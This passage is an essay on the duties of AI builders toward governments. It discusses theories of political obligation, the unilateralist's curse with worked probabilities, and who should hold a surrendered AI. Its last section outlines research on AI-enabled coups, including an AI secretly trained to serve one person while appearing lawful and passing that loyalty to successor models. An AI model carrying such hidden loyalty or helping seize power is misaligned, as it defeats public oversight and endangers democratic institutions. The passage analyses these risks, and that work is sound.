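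The proposal is weaker now that ordinary models can describe images, because a huge number of good descriptions is mostly evidence of a huge number of chips. A company might pass with an unremarkable program. Yampolskiy assumed that the inventor could keep adding faster hardware, but the hobbyist cannot, so he would fail however brilliant his program was. Sixteen H100s could spend about 19 million operations on each image, roughly a hundredth of what a small model with a billion weights needs to produce one token.

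The method is also not strictly zero-knowledge, because the graders keep the answers and a rival could use them to train a model. Passing the test shows that someone has access to a system, not that he built it, so an impostor could pass by secretly renting a company's model. The method also protects only the system's design. Yampolskiy assumed that the inventor could hide his machines and his identity, but a successful proof would give powerful people a strong reason to look for him.

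A hobbyist would do better with a few problems that are hard to solve and easy to check, such as open mathematical conjectures whose proofs a computer can verify. He could publish the proofs without revealing his method, and would need far less computing. Companies can more simply let a tester send tasks to the model over the internet while the weights stay on their own machines. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol this way, under a confidentiality agreement. A hobbyist could make the same offer through a lawyer, but the tester would have to trust that the answers came from his machine and that he had not told the model to underperform.

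## Does a researcher have a duty to obey a democratic government that demands the project?

A government that can send police to a hobbyist's house has power over him, but it may not have authority. Wolff (1970), in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, defines authority as the right to command and to receive obedience, and power as the ability to compel. A robber with a gun has power over his victim but no right to the wallet. The argument that a democratic government has authority over an AI project goes like this:

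1. A legitimate democratic state has a right to obedience within its proper scope.
2. Preventing grave risk to others falls within that scope.
3. The demand is a proper exercise of that right.
4. So the researcher must comply.

Philosophers call this duty political obligation, which means doing what the law requires because the law requires it, whatever one thinks of the particular act. Hardly anyone now thinks the duty is absolute, so to say that the researcher must comply means that he should comply unless he has a weightier reason not to.

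The claim about scope is the least controversial. Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, defined political power as a right to make and enforce laws "only for the public good", and preventing disasters surely counts. The claim covers an order to make a project safe, but a government that wants the model for a purpose unrelated to the danger needs a different argument. Whether a particular demand is a proper exercise of the state's right depends largely on procedure, such as whether the official had the legal power to make it.

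Whether a democratic state has a right to obedience is much more disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007), no theory of this right is widely accepted. The theories also have quite different implications for someone who builds an AI.

### Consent

Locke (1690), in *Second Treatise of Government*, held that nobody comes under political power without consenting to it. People who agree to form a community also agree to accept the majority's decisions, since a community that needed everyone's consent for every decision would fall apart at once. Most people have never expressly agreed to this, so Locke relied on tacit consent, which he thought a person gives by owning land in a country, lodging there for a week or even travelling on its roads.

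David Hume thought it absurd to say that people consent to a government by staying in its country. He compared it to saying that a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea. A hobbyist who has always lived in the country where he was born is in much the same position. A company is more likely to have given real consent, for instance by signing a government contract, and an engineer may have sworn to keep official secrets. But agreeing to supply one service doesn't commit a company to handing over its model's weights.

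Locke's theory also implies that someone who has consented only tacitly no longer has a duty to obey once he gives up his property and leaves the country. This is awkward because a builder could end his duty by emigrating with his model's weights, even though the model would be just as dangerous to the people he left behind.

The American philosopher David Estlund has tried to repair consent theory by arguing that a refusal can be void if it was wrong to refuse, just as wrongful consent can be void when someone agrees to become a slave. If a builder ought to accept reasonable safety rules, his refusal does not free him from them. Critics reply that the reasons his refusal is wrong may be enough to bind him, in which case consent adds nothing. That seems right for a dangerous AI project. The builder should accept the rules because other people could die, and it hardly matters whether we imagine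 him agreeing to them.

### Fair play

In 1955 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed a different basis for the duty. He argued that people who restrict their own freedom under common rules have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited from theirs. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, adopted the idea but required that the arrangement be reasonably just and that the person have voluntarily accepted its benefits or used the opportunities it offers. According to Pomona College's *Hart on Natural Rights*, Hart himself held that people don't take on these duties voluntarily.

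Fair play is a strong argument for obeying when other developers have already stopped. Suppose a government orders ten companies to halt and nine obey. If the tenth carries on, it takes advantage of the nine, because their restraint makes it safer and gives it a lead over them. The argument is much weaker if the government orders only one company to stop, because its rivals are then showing no restraint for it to exploit.

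Robert Nozick objected that the principle would let people impose duties on us by doing us favours we never asked for. He imagined neighbours who set up a public entertainment system and assign every resident a day to run it. Even if you have sometimes enjoyed the programmes, surely you don't owe a day's work. A. John Simmons, a leading sceptic about political obligation, added that we cannot refuse goods such as public order and national defence, so we receive them without really accepting them.

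George Klosko replies that acceptance doesn't matter if the goods are indispensable and worth the burdens they place on us, and if those burdens are shared fairly. Protection from an AI catastrophe could plausibly meet this standard, but the entertainment system does not.

Rawls thought that better-placed people have stronger obligations of fairness, because they can make more use of what the system offers. A large AI company relies on courts to enforce its contracts and on police to protect its data centre, and it may have hired many graduates of public universities. The hobbyist has used the same roads and schools as everybody else, so on Rawls's view he may have no obligation of fairness to obey.

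### Natural duty and democratic equality

Rawls still thought everyone has a natural duty to support just institutions, whether or not they have agreed to anything. We must comply with such institutions where they exist and apply to us. Where they don't exist, we must help establish them, at least when this requires little sacrifice. Even an unjust law can bind us if the society is reasonably just overall and the law is not too unjust. So a hobbyist cannot refuse to stop merely because the regulator chose a silly compute threshold.

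Jeremy Waldron and Thomas Christiano argue that the institutions should be democratic. People who sincerely try to be just still disagree about what justice requires, yet they need common rules. Waldron defends majority voting because it gives neither side's opinion more weight than the other's. Christiano points out that people have different backgrounds, tend to favour their own interests and make mistakes. He argues that someone who imposes his own judgement on others under these conditions fails to treat them as equals, while a democratic procedure treats everyone as equals in a way that even the losers of a vote can see.

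The best argument against a builder who wants to carry on in defiance of an order is that he is deciding how much danger millions of other people should live with. He may be right that the benefits are worth, say, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, but those people have no more reason to accept his judgement than he has to accept theirs. A company's directors are in no better position, since they answer to shareholders, who are a small fraction of the people at risk.

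The argument is incomplete because the danger may cross borders. Canadians cannot vote on what the United States government permits, yet an American model could harm them. An American order to stop the project protects them too, but the American government has no democratic authority to expose them to risk by letting the project continue or taking it over.

Simmons raises a related problem for all natural duty theories. If people have a duty to support just institutions, why must they support their own country's rather than better ones elsewhere? Waldron answers that we most need common rules with the people we live among, because we deal with them most often. That answer is less convincing for AI, where a builder may endanger people he will never meet. But his own government is usually the one that can inspect his machines and make him stop, which gives him a practical reason to deal with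 it first.

### Competence

Estlund's main theory of democracy, epistemic proceduralism, also takes into account how good the decisions are. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he argues that democratic decisions bind us because the procedure tends to do better than chance, and because that claim is acceptable from every reasonable point of view. He compares it to a jury. We should normally respect the verdict of a fair trial even when the jury gets it wrong, but we wouldn't owe that respect to a jury that tossed a coin. Expertise alone doesn't give anyone the right to rule either. A builder may well understand his system better than any official does, but that doesn't entitle him to decide for everyone.

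The argument's weak point is its assumption that the government does better than chance. Yudkowsky's doubts about officials judging designs are one objection to that assumption, but they are a much weaker objection to an order to wait until someone has tested the model.

Joseph Raz made authority depend even more directly on what it does for the person who obeys. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority normally binds you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following its orders than by deciding for yourself. Its orders then replace some of those reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. Because people differ in what they know, the same law may bind one person and not another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz denied that the subjects of any existing state have a general duty to obey its laws.

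On this view, a safety agency may well have authority over a hobbyist who can't test his model properly, but it may have less over the company's best engineers, who know more than the agency does. That is an odd result, because the company's model is probably the more dangerous one.

However, an authority can also help people coordinate. Ten companies may all believe that they should slow down, but none may dare to do so alone. If an order binds all of them, each can do what it already had reason to do. Even the best engineer cannot solve this problem through expertise, so under Raz's theory the company has a good reason to obey a general halt. It has much less reason to obey an order telling its engineers how to build a safe model.

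### The case against any duty to obey

Wolff thinks no actual state has a right to be obeyed. In his view, people who can reason about their choices have a duty to take responsibility for them, which means deciding for themselves what is right. They may take advice, but if they do something simply because an official told them to, they give up their autonomy and are still responsible for what they do. Wolff makes an exception only for a direct democracy in which every citizen approves every law, and no actual state works that way.

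A person can reject a government's authority and still follow its orders. Wolff imagines a passenger on a sinking ship who follows the captain's orders because confusion would make things worse. The passenger would do the same if another passenger had taken charge, so he complies without accepting anyone's authority. An AI researcher who agreed with Wolff could shut down his project on the government's order for the same reason.

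Critics point out that Wolff's principle also seems to rule out promises and contracts, since they too limit what we may decide later. Even Simmons calls the argument a failed attempt. Wolff himself allows that it can be reasonable to defer to a doctor. If a hobbyist knows little about computer security, a competent agency is in much the same position as the doctor.

Simmons argues more modestly that each theory of political obligation fails to cover most people, not that such obligation is impossible. His argument is harder to answer. Few people have consented, most receive public benefits without accepting them in the way that fair play requires, and a duty to support justice doesn't tie anyone to one particular state. *Obligation, political* (Simmons 2019) describes the sceptics' position as the view that all or most citizens have no political obligations, even in just or decent states.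 This need not mean that citizens should resist the state, only that they have no general moral reason to do something just because the state commands it.

Some philosophers respond by combining the theories. Consent might bind a military contractor, fair play might bind a company whose rivals have stopped, and natural duty might bind everyone else. Simmons doubts that several unsatisfactory principles can add up to a satisfactory one. He would be right if the principles bound no one, but consent and fair play seem to bind some people and not others. A government that wants to stop an AI company may only need to show that they bind that company.

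Michael Huemer goes further than Simmons and defends a society without a state. In *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013), he asks us to imagine a private person doing what governments do. If your neighbour locked vandals in his basement and then demanded that you pay for the service, you would call him a kidnapper and an extortionist. Huemer thinks no theory explains why a government may do such things when your neighbour may not.

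But his comparison supports only a government that wants to stop a dangerous project. If a man were making nerve gas in his kitchen, his neighbours could force him to stop without having any authority over him, and so could the police. That wouldn't entitle them to keep the gas for themselves, so the comparison doesn't support a government that wants to take over the project.

So the sceptics' arguments leave intact a duty not to expose other people to serious danger without a very good reason. This duty does not come from the state, so a builder has it even without an order. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*, when morality already requires an act, political obligation adds a further reason to do it.

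Even a small chance of danger can be reason enough to stop. Suppose a project has a 2% chance of being dangerous, as flagged projects did in the earlier illustration, and a dangerous one would kill 1,000 people. Carrying on would then kill 20 people on average, which is far too many to accept for the sake of a hobby.

This duty cannot fully replace political authority. A builder who sincerely believes his system is harmless will see no reason to stop, and in that dispute it matters a great deal whether the government has a right to decide. The duty also does not require him to give the project to anyone, since he could satisfy it by deleting the model if that would remove the danger.

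### Stopping, reporting and handing over

A duty to stop is the easiest to justify, because stopping requires no work from the builder and he can start again if the order turns out to be a mistake. Natural duty and democratic equality support obeying such an order, and if the project is dangerous, so does the sceptics' duty not to endanger others. But a company that halts may lose customers or its lead over a rival, so the longer the halt lasts, the better the government's reasons need to be.

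A duty to report a project without being asked needs a different argument, because there is no order to obey. If the law requires everyone with such a project to register it, the government has in effect asked the builder to report. Otherwise, the argument for reporting rests on the danger to others and on the second half of Rawls's natural duty, which is to help set up just arrangements where none exist. Rawls limited this part to cases where helping requires little sacrifice, so it binds a well-known company more clearly than a hobbyist, who may lose his machines.

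Reporting matters most when the builder cannot remove the danger on his own. If the weights may have leaked, or others are likely to find the same method soon, the people who could prepare defences need to know. But if he has the only copy, deletes it, and has good reason to think nobody else is close, reporting does little good and may spread the idea.

The duty to hand over the project or help the government use it is the hardest to justify. A stopped project is normally no danger, so the government needs a further reason for wanting it. It may have one if, for example, the builder's security is so poor that thieves could steal the weights, or if officials need to study the model to protect hospitals from attacks that other people could soon make with similar systems. But if officials then do something terrible with their copy, the builder will have helped them.

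Rawls's account of conscientious refusal covers this kind of situation. He defines it as failing to comply with a more or less direct legal order, for reasons of conscience, when the authorities know about it. Civil disobedience, by contrast, is a public appeal to the majority's sense of justice and usually aims to change a law or policy. Someone who refuses an order may have no hope of persuading anybody. Rawls calls it conscientious evasion if the person disobeys in secret, as people did when they broke the fugitive slave laws.

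Rawls's main example is a soldier ordered to commit an illegal act of war. The soldier may refuse if he reasonably and conscientiously believes the order plainly violates the principles of just conduct in war. His duty not to become "the agent of grave injustice and evil to another" then outweighs his duty to obey. He doesn't have to carry out an evil command while he waits for an appeal.

Rawls also counts Henry David Thoreau's refusal to pay a tax as conscientious refusal, because Thoreau thought that paying would make him an agent of injustice. An engineer who supplies a model is further from the killing than the soldier, but the weights of a model used to choose targets contribute more directly to a killing than one man's taxes do. But obeying an order to stop a project rarely makes the builder an agent of injustice. He might claim that his AI was about to save lives and that people would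 die if he stopped, but he would need strong evidence.

Conscience does not excuse every refusal to obey the law. Rawls points out that the law may forbid human sacrifice however sincere the believers are. A researcher who believes he has a sacred mission to create a superhuman mind has no more right to endanger people who don't share his faith.

An order to hand over know-how raises a further problem, because the government would be forcing someone to work for it. The closest comparison in Rawls is conscription, which he considered a drastic interference with liberty, acceptable only when needed to defend liberty itself. He also wanted the burden to fall as evenly as possible. Forcing a few engineers to work on a military model because of what they know would be a very uneven form of conscription. A government can more easily justify taking a copy of a file and paying for it.

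Jason Brennan would allow the builder to do more than refuse. In *When All Else Fails* (2018), he argues that we may resist a government agent in whatever ways we could resist a private person committing the same injustice. If you may lie to a gangster to prevent a murder, you may lie to an official for the same purpose. By this reasoning, a builder might be justified in secretly deleting the weights to keep them from a government planning a massacre.

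Brennan's principle can mislead a builder who wrongly believes he is preventing an injustice, and it does not permit him to use more force or deceit than he needs. It also does not protect a builder whose own project is the threat, because an official may stop him if other people could rightly do so.

### How the duties apply

Suppose an agency orders a hobbyist to stop fine-tuning an open-weight model that has become good at breaking into company networks. He thinks the agency has misread the test results, and since most alarms are false, he may well be right. He should stop anyway and appeal, because stopping only delays his work, while carrying on could do great harm to strangers if he is wrong. The fact that anyone else can download the original model gives him no right to run the more dangerous version he has made. If the agency sends no inspector for a year, he has less reason to comply,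 because the order no longer looks like a serious attempt to prevent harm. If the agency also demands his machines, it needs a further reason, such as evidence that he has secretly restarted the project.

A company faces a harder choice if a defence ministry orders it to supply its weights for a military use that its leaders think is wrong. If the leaders have good grounds to expect that the ministry will use the model to kill civilians deliberately, they may refuse and probably should. Rawls discusses a similar problem for conscripts. A man who is willing to join the army but not to commit crimes may be unable to resist once he is inside. If he is likely enough to receive flagrantly unjust orders, he may have a duty to refuse service. The company also has to decide beforehand, because once the ministry has the weights, the company can no longer refuse any use of them.

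The leaders have a weaker case if the use is lawful and they merely dislike the country's defence policy. Voters have as much right to an opinion on that policy as the company does, and Rawls's argument requires a plain violation of principles of justice. Even so, the ministry should have to show that it needs this model. It has no good reason to force the company to help if it could buy an adequate model from a willing supplier. But a company that has already promised the weights in a contract should keep its promise unless the use is gravely unjust.

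Rawls wrote for a nearly just society. Simmons (2010) explains in *Disobedience and Its Objects* that Rawls meant a constitutional democracy that still contains some serious injustices. In such a country the company should refuse openly and give its reasons. Secretly supplying a weakened model would be much harder to defend, because soldiers or civilians might die when it failed. Refusing to help is also different from obstructing officials who come with a court order to copy the weights themselves. The company's leaders can avoid taking part in wrongdoing by doing nothing, so they would need evidence of a very serious injustice to justify deleting the files.

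A hobbyist may discover something dangerous before any official knows he exists. If no law requires him to register, he is not disobeying anyone by keeping quiet. He should still stop running the system and keep the weights off any machine connected to the internet. If he believes others will soon find the same method, he should warn people who can prepare for it, even if doing so does him some harm, because many lives may depend on the warning. He can tell them what the system does without explaining how to build it, and he can go through a lawyer to protect his identity. A company in the same position has much less excuse for silence.

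## Should a researcher who disagrees with the government trust their own judgment?

A builder who disagrees with the government about his project may not be the only person who could have built it. If ten people discover the same dangerous method and nine keep quiet, the tenth can still publish it. The most optimistic of the ten therefore decides for everyone, however sensible the group is on average. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

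They adapted the idea from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item is worth. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

### The model

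Suppose N people can each take some action, such as releasing a model, whose true value for the world, V, is unknown. Each person's estimate equals V plus a random error, and each person acts if their estimate is positive. If V is negative, each person has some probability p of making an error large enough for the action to look good. The probability that at least one person acts is then 1 − (1 − p)^N.

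If ten people each have a 10% chance of error, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, which leaves a 65% chance that somebody releases the model. The risk would be 10% with one person and 96% with thirty.

Nobody in this model is selfish, and people underestimate the value as often as they overestimate it. The errors still don't cancel out, because nine cautious people cannot stop a tenth from going ahead. If builders also tend to be optimistic about their own work, p is higher and the problem is worse.

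The calculation assumes that people err independently. If all ten rely on the same safety test and interpret it the same way, they will be right or wrong together, and the risk will be closer to 10% than 65%.

The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If ten people must all agree to a good plan and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the plan fails 65% of the time. Davis (2020) applied this to censorship in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*. If any one member of a review panel can forbid publication, the panel will forbid too much. Davis also suspected that people sometimes invoke the curse to protect a group's power.

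### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the effect. The simplest way is to share evidence and talk, which works best when the builders know one another and can do so safely. The heads of AI companies know who their rivals are, but a hobbyist may not know who else has found his method. Explaining a dangerous discovery can also be as harmful as publishing it, and people who have shared everything may still disagree.

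A builder who cannot talk to the others can ask what he would believe if they had all held back, since his decision only changes the outcome in that case. Suppose there are three builders, each of whom judges correctly 75% of the time, and a release is as likely to be good as bad. If one thinks the release is good and the other two think it is bad, the first has only a 25% chance of being right, so he should hold back too.

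*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* describes a complication. If all three reason this way, none of them will ever release anything. Their silence is then no longer evidence of what they think, and each is back to relying on his own judgement. One solution is for a builder who favours release to act on that judgement only some of the time. For 15 people who are each right 75% of the time, the best probability is about 14.5%. The post's formulas give these results:

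| How the 15 people decide | A harmful release goes ahead | A good release does not |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows his own judgement | 98.7% | almost never |
| Each acts on a favourable judgement 14.5% of the time | 43% | 18% |
| They take a majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Careful reasoning in isolation more than halves the risk of a harmful release, but a vote nearly eliminates it.

The remaining remedy is to let a group or an institution decide, even if you think it is wrong. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought." It works if everyone who could act defers to the same decision. If the builders cannot hold a vote, each can try to predict its result, but this fails if the optimists assume that everybody agrees with them.

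### Publishing, continuing and refusing

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case, because one person can do it irreversibly. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, a model that generates text, because it feared misuse. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes how Connor Leahy, a student, trained his own version in about a week on a large cluster of Google's chips. After discussing it with other people, he decided not to release it.

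Leahy also learned that he had misjudged his model. After getting help from OpenAI, he reported in *Addendum* that it was much weaker than the original GPT-2. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, its uncertainty was roughly equivalent to choosing among 109 equally likely words, compared with about 9 for the original.

Other students then released their own copy. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that many people could replicate the model and that it would help detect machine-written text. Leahy's restraint therefore didn't keep such a model from the public. OpenAI later made the original public too, as the last step of a planned staged release (*GPT-2 1.5B release*). By 2024, anyone could train a similar model for about $20 (Willison, *GPT-2 five years later*). The episode illustrates how the least worried person determines whether a model is released, but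 it wasn't a disaster.

A builder who continues in secret prevents others from correcting him. He also doesn't know how many people have considered the same project. That number should include people who could have built the system but stopped early because they thought it too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues point out that leaving such people out of a vote would skew it towards the enthusiasts. A company that continues in secret has more people to consult, but they share an employer and often a financial stake.

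A developer who refuses an order to stop keeps building. If ten companies must all stop to keep the public safe, any one of them can defeat the effort by refusing. But a developer who stops and refuses only to hand over the model changes little. That refusal blocks the government only if nobody else can supply a similar system. Otherwise, the government will get one from whichever company objects least.

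### Surrender as the unilateral act

Suppose ten builders each have a dangerous system and any of them can give it to a government. Officials can copy the weights, so nobody can reverse the transfer. If the transfer would do more harm than good and each builder has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise, there is again a 65% chance that the government gets the system. The builder who trusts the government most will hand it over. He imposes that trust on the other nine and on everyone else, even if he believes he is being modest by putting the government's judgement above his own.

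In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction. At first he told nobody, but when war broke out he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues, who give this example, write that his disclosure "unilaterally triggered" Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat.

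A hobbyist who volunteers his system is in Rotblat's position. A company that obeys a lawful order addressed to all ten builders is not acting unilaterally, because one public body has decided for all of them. If it offers more than the order requires, it is volunteering too.

Even a lawful order settles the matter only within one country. Bostrom and colleagues warn that if everyone defers to national law, the decision falls to the most optimistic nation. If ten governments could each put a dangerous system to use, one could do so even if the other nine chose not to.

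A builder who is unsure whether to surrender a system can stop work and wait, since he can still hand it over later but couldn't take it back. If surrender is a good idea and nine other people are in a position to do it, one of them will probably realise this, so his own caution does little harm. Waiting is riskier if he is the only person who can act, for instance the only one who could warn hospitals of an attack. The unilateralist's curse then gives him no extra reason to doubt himself.

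### The case for mavericks

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that unilateral action has usually helped the world and that people already face heavy pressure to conform. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people's instinct to conform may already correct for the curse, in which case adding a deliberate rule to conform would overcorrect.

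Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support their principle. They reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that science now rewards independence far more than it once did. A list of successful rebels is also a poor guide to irreversible actions. The doctors who adopted handwashing, for example, could have stopped if it had turned out to be useless.

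Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, is a harder case. Most officials with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the vote could include outsiders, who might have wanted to know. But outsiders can't judge whether to release a secret they don't know. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, proposes imagining how people would vote if they knew the secret.

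This matters for AI because the people who could build a dangerous system are a tiny fraction of those it could harm. Agreement among insiders is also weak evidence when they have something to hide. A builder who learns that officials plan to use his system for a crime has a good reason to expose the plan, but he can do that without publishing the weights.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that existing institutions often deal with the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials are designed to catch the dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI involves all three.

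### Do officials judge better?

Deferring to officials can make sense even if they judge no better than builders. Bostrom and colleagues show that even a rule letting the tallest person decide would remove the unilateralist's curse, because only one person's error would then matter. Suppose each of ten builders would wrongly approve 10% of harmful releases, and an agency would wrongly approve 30%. The agency would still let through fewer than half as many as the builders would if each acted alone. Its accuracy still matters, because an agency that bad might also block many good projects.

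Builders know more about how their own systems work, but officials may know more about foreign projects, likely attackers, and how many other people have found the same method and held back. A hobbyist can hardly find out how many others have held back, and unlike a leading company, he probably can't test his system well either.

The experts who test a system rarely decide what to do with it. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, describes Thinthread, a surveillance program that William Binney started as a senior official at the US National Security Agency. Thinthread encrypted people's data automatically, and analysts could read a person's data only if a judge found probable cause to link that person to a serious crime. The agency cancelled the program shortly before the attacks of September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked those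 protections. One case can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that an agency with good experts can still make a bad decision.

Both sides also have something to gain. Armstrong notes that scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them defended their work partly through internal reviews and reviews by colleagues with similar priorities. AI companies have revenue to protect. Officials may want a powerful system for military use, in which case they are not neutral judges of whether it should be handed over.

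Armstrong says that if industry has captured a regulator, companies must take responsibility for safety themselves. That gives a developer a reason to be stricter than the regulator. A developer who thinks the government is too relaxed about his model can choose not to release it, but if he acts on the opinion that the government is too cautious, he puts other people at risk if he is wrong.

A government may employ thousands of people who can still make a large mistake together. If nine officials judge independently and each is wrong 10% of the time, a majority will be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. But if all nine rely on the same report, they will be wrong as often as the report is. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem among AI agents, which can make the same errors if they share a base model and can also drift towards one another's wrong answers.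 If the builder and the agency both ask the same AI whether a project is safe, their agreement adds little evidence that the answer is correct.

### Getting a second opinion

A builder can get some of the benefit of a vote by consulting a few people he trusts. If he and two peers each have an independent 10% chance of error, and he follows the majority of the three, he will wrongly go ahead 2.8% of the time. If all ten builders did this, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 65% to 25%. If each consulted four peers, it would fall to about 8%.

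The peers a researcher consults should form their opinions before they hear his, and they shouldn't all get their ideas from the same place. One commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that if most people follow the same guru, their agreement reflects one opinion. A company should therefore also consult people outside it. Each extra person could leak information, so a builder should keep his method to himself.

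Outside evaluators can correct a builder's mistakes about his own system, as OpenAI did for Leahy. A lawyer can tell the builder whether the law already gives the decision to a particular agency, but has no special ability to judge whether the system is dangerous.

A builder who is considering surrender could also insist that both the legislature and the executive approve it. If each wrongly approves a harmful transfer 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will approve it only 4% of the time. But if each also wrongly rejects a good transfer 20% of the time, at least one will block it 36% of the time. That error rate is acceptable when the system is switched off and secure, but not when thieves may be about to steal it. The legislators also need their own advisers, because approval based entirely on the ministry's briefing adds almost no protection. A company can ask for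 a hearing with independent experts, while a hobbyist would probably have to persuade their own representative to find someone who can judge the claim.

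## Would the AI be safer with a democratic government than with anyone else?

The custodian of a surrendered AI is whoever holds its weights and decides what it does. A good custodian answers to the public, can't easily use the system to seize power, protects the weights from theft, knows how to make AI safe, and doesn't provoke an AI race between countries. A democratic government is more accountable than a private owner, but its leaders may be better placed to seize power.

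Transferring the AI can make it more dangerous. A hobbyist with sixteen H100s can hold one copy of a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, while one of the largest data centres could hold more than 30,000 copies. If the hobbyist has found a method that nobody else knows, a recipient with such a data centre can do far more with it than he could. A company already has the data centre, so a transfer mostly changes who controls the AI.

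### The case against private owners

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers an extreme case in which somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any work people can, and it improves so quickly that its owner could overpower every rival. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, thinks that in a company this power would fall to the chief executive or, at best, to the largest shareholders. A board can normally dismiss a chief executive, but he might outwit its members, win them over, or ignore them once AI does the company's work. Elected governments have a mandate from voters and experience of controlling political power, which company boards were not designed to do.

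A company is less accountable to the public than a democratic government, but Forethought also thinks it is less likely to end up ruling the world. The company's own government has soldiers and police, can monitor the company, and can take it over if it becomes too strong. A powerful government is harder to stop because nobody has that kind of power over it, although other countries might threaten war or cut off supplies needed to make chips.

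Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that the results "could be extremely dystopian" if one person or company used a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone, according to The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way*. The Information reported in October that he had described three possible futures to his staff. Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"* lists them as an international inspectorate, a joint laboratory of the leading companies, and a single company so far ahead that it could shut down everyone else's chips. None of the three was a takeover by a national government. Altman called the single-company future terrible and seemed to favour the inspectorate.

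In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not control. He points to Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% but continues to develop it. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman adds that the owners should get no compensation and calls the matter "a sovereignty question".

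He had argued more fully in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* that only the state has power to match the owners', and that companies can hardly object to public control after insisting that AI is vital to national security. But he also proposed using the growing powers of the presidency and threatening to add justices to the Supreme Court if it stood in the way. A president who took over the companies this way would gain a powerful AI while weakening the courts that should restrain his use of it.

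Financial pressure is a less dramatic reason to distrust private owners. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, note that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic set out to avoid the faults of corporate AI and then gave in to the market. According to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade and would still owe about $414 billion of it if it paused development. That obligation gives it a strong incentive not to pause.

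That is a good reason to give somebody outside the company the power to stop it, but a licensing authority could have that power without owning any of the company. Part-ownership might even make matters worse. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake. A stake that small would not let the government control OpenAI, but it would give officials a financial reason to want the company to grow.

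### How a few officials could take power

Even a dictator needs other people's help. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, civil servants can stall and workers can strike. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this check on power. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely have them, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same. Machines could replace those soldiers without being designed to uphold democratic institutions.

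A head of state could take power in roughly these steps:

1. The government merges the leading AI projects into one, for reasons of national security. No independent developer can then match its systems or check them.
2. Officials restrict the most dangerous abilities, such as hacking and weapons design, to a few people. The head of state is one of them, and gains exclusive access to advice that neither the legislature nor the courts can get.
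3. The government replaces soldiers and civil servants with AI systems. As commander-in-chief, the head of state asks for systems that obey him, and the designers fail to specify what happens if his orders break the law.
4. He uses the AI to watch opponents, plan campaigns and find gaps in the constitution.
5. When the legislature or the courts resist, he sends loyal machines against them and hacks the machines that would not obey.

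A leader would not need the whole army for the last step. A few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening. He could also take the first three steps without planning a coup, since each has an innocent purpose, and he would then already have the means if he were later tempted.

Forethought also describes a less visible route, in which someone trains an AI to serve them secretly while it appears to obey the law. If that AI helps build its successors, it can pass the loyalty on. The person most likely to do this is an executive at a leading company, so nationalization might not solve the problem. Even if the government seized a model, tested it and used it in the army, the model could still serve its former owner.

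All this assumes AI much more capable than the systems of 2025, when Forethought published the report. AI's hacking ability has since improved quickly, as AISI's exercises showed, but seizing power through the army also requires machines that can replace soldiers. A leader would not need such machines to win elections or find legal loopholes, so he might be able to dismantle the checks on his power long before he could replace his soldiers.

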